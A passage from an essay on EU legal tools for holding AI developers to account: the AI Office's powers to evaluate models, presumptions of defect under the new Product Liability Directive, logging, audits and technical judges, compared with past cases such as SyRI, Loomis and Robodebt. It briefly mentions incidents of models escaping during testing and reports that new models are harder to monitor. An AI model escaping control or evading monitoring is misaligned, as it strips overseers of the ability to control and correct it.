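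The office may then evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so if the information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate serious risks that the most powerful models pose across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works:

- The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the access the developer's own employees have.
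- It can order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.
- It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with AI developers in the previous 12 months or more.
- In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

No court in the four main cases had nearly this much access. The urgent measures also address harm that cannot be undone. The Commission can order a company to stop offering a model on its servers, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

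So far the Commission has used only the first step. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

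The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies, and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

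The main legal dispute is whether the act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the act covers models that escape during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the act does not cover such models, it applies only after the most dangerous moment in these cases, which came before release.

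A similar power over SyRI would have settled whether it was the simple decision tree the State described, and might have shown whether it worked. The AI Act's power would not have applied, because SyRI was not a general-purpose model. The claimants also might not have seen the results, since the 2026 regulation gives the company under investigation, but not people who say its model harmed them, access to the Commission's file.

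### Presumed defects under the new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) gives injured people more direct help. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

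In a hypothetical case, an AI app advises a man with diabetes to inject three times his usual dose of insulin, and he ends up in the hospital.

1. He shows the court the app's message and his hospital record. If his claim is plausible, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and can protect its trade secrets.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
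3. An overdose is the typical result of such a defect, so the court also presumes that the defect caused his injury.
4. If the company discloses its files but the technology is too complex for him to prove the defect, the court must presume one as long as he shows that it is likely.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that he had entered the wrong weight.

The fourth step suits models that nobody can fully explain. The directive also deals with models that change. A company remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to provide a necessary safety update, as long as it controls the software.

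A defense in Article 11 could undo much of this, because it frees a developer from liability if the developer proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of opaque models will probably rely on it. The defense should fail for the insulin app, because ordinary testing would have revealed triple doses even if nobody could explain them. It might succeed for a fault that appears only after a rare combination of words.

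The directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. A refused loan or a lost driver account is not enough. Companies cannot claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the break-in.

A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have eased the burden of proof in a wider range of claims. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Socialists in the European Parliament want it back, while the center-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act is enough. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and it does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

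National governments must also write the product directive into their own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so injured Austrians may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

None of the four main cases would have qualified for compensation under the directive. But a similar presumption would have helped Loomis, who could not prove that the software raised his score because he was a man. The court would have accepted his account unless the State or Northpointe produced evidence against it. His sentence might have stood anyway, since Horne said the score had made no difference.

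### Records, audits and technical judges

Records would have made the biggest difference in the Uber case. If Uber had logged which employee opened each driver's file and what they looked at and decided, the court could in 2021 have tested Uber's claim about human review, two years earlier than it did. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* takes the same approach to agents and predicts that compliance will depend more on reconstructing an agent's inputs, actions, approvals and results than on reading the model's account of its own reasoning.

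Such logs would take little storage, since records of a million decisions at 10 kilobytes each would fit on a phone. The logs should also name the version of the model, and the operator should keep a copy of that version so that an expert can rerun a disputed decision after the company has replaced it. But records written by the operator can be incomplete, as the Horizon case showed, so a court would still need a way to check them.

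**Independent audits** would have helped most with Robodebt. An auditor with the power to check debts against payslips could have exposed the error in 2017, when the Ombudsman cleared the scheme after relying heavily on what officials disclosed. Such an audit would not have settled whether averaging was lawful, but it would have made the practice much harder for the government to defend.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes instead that private bodies authorized by the government certify AI developers. Developers that joined would get clearer rules and protection from some lawsuits, but an undeserved certificate could block the lawsuits that might expose it. If the Ombudsman's favorable report had protected the Australian government in this way, the Robodebt class action might never have gone ahead.

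Some courts already have judges with technical training. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for much of the EU, can add one to its panels. Such a judge in *Loomis* might have noticed that the opinion confused different measures of accuracy, and might have asked for results from Wisconsin.

A specialist AI court would probably miss many important cases. None of the four main cases would obviously have belonged there, because each was decided under another area of law, such as sentencing or welfare. Technical advisers available to any judge would help in more of these disputes, as long as the parties could see and answer their advice.
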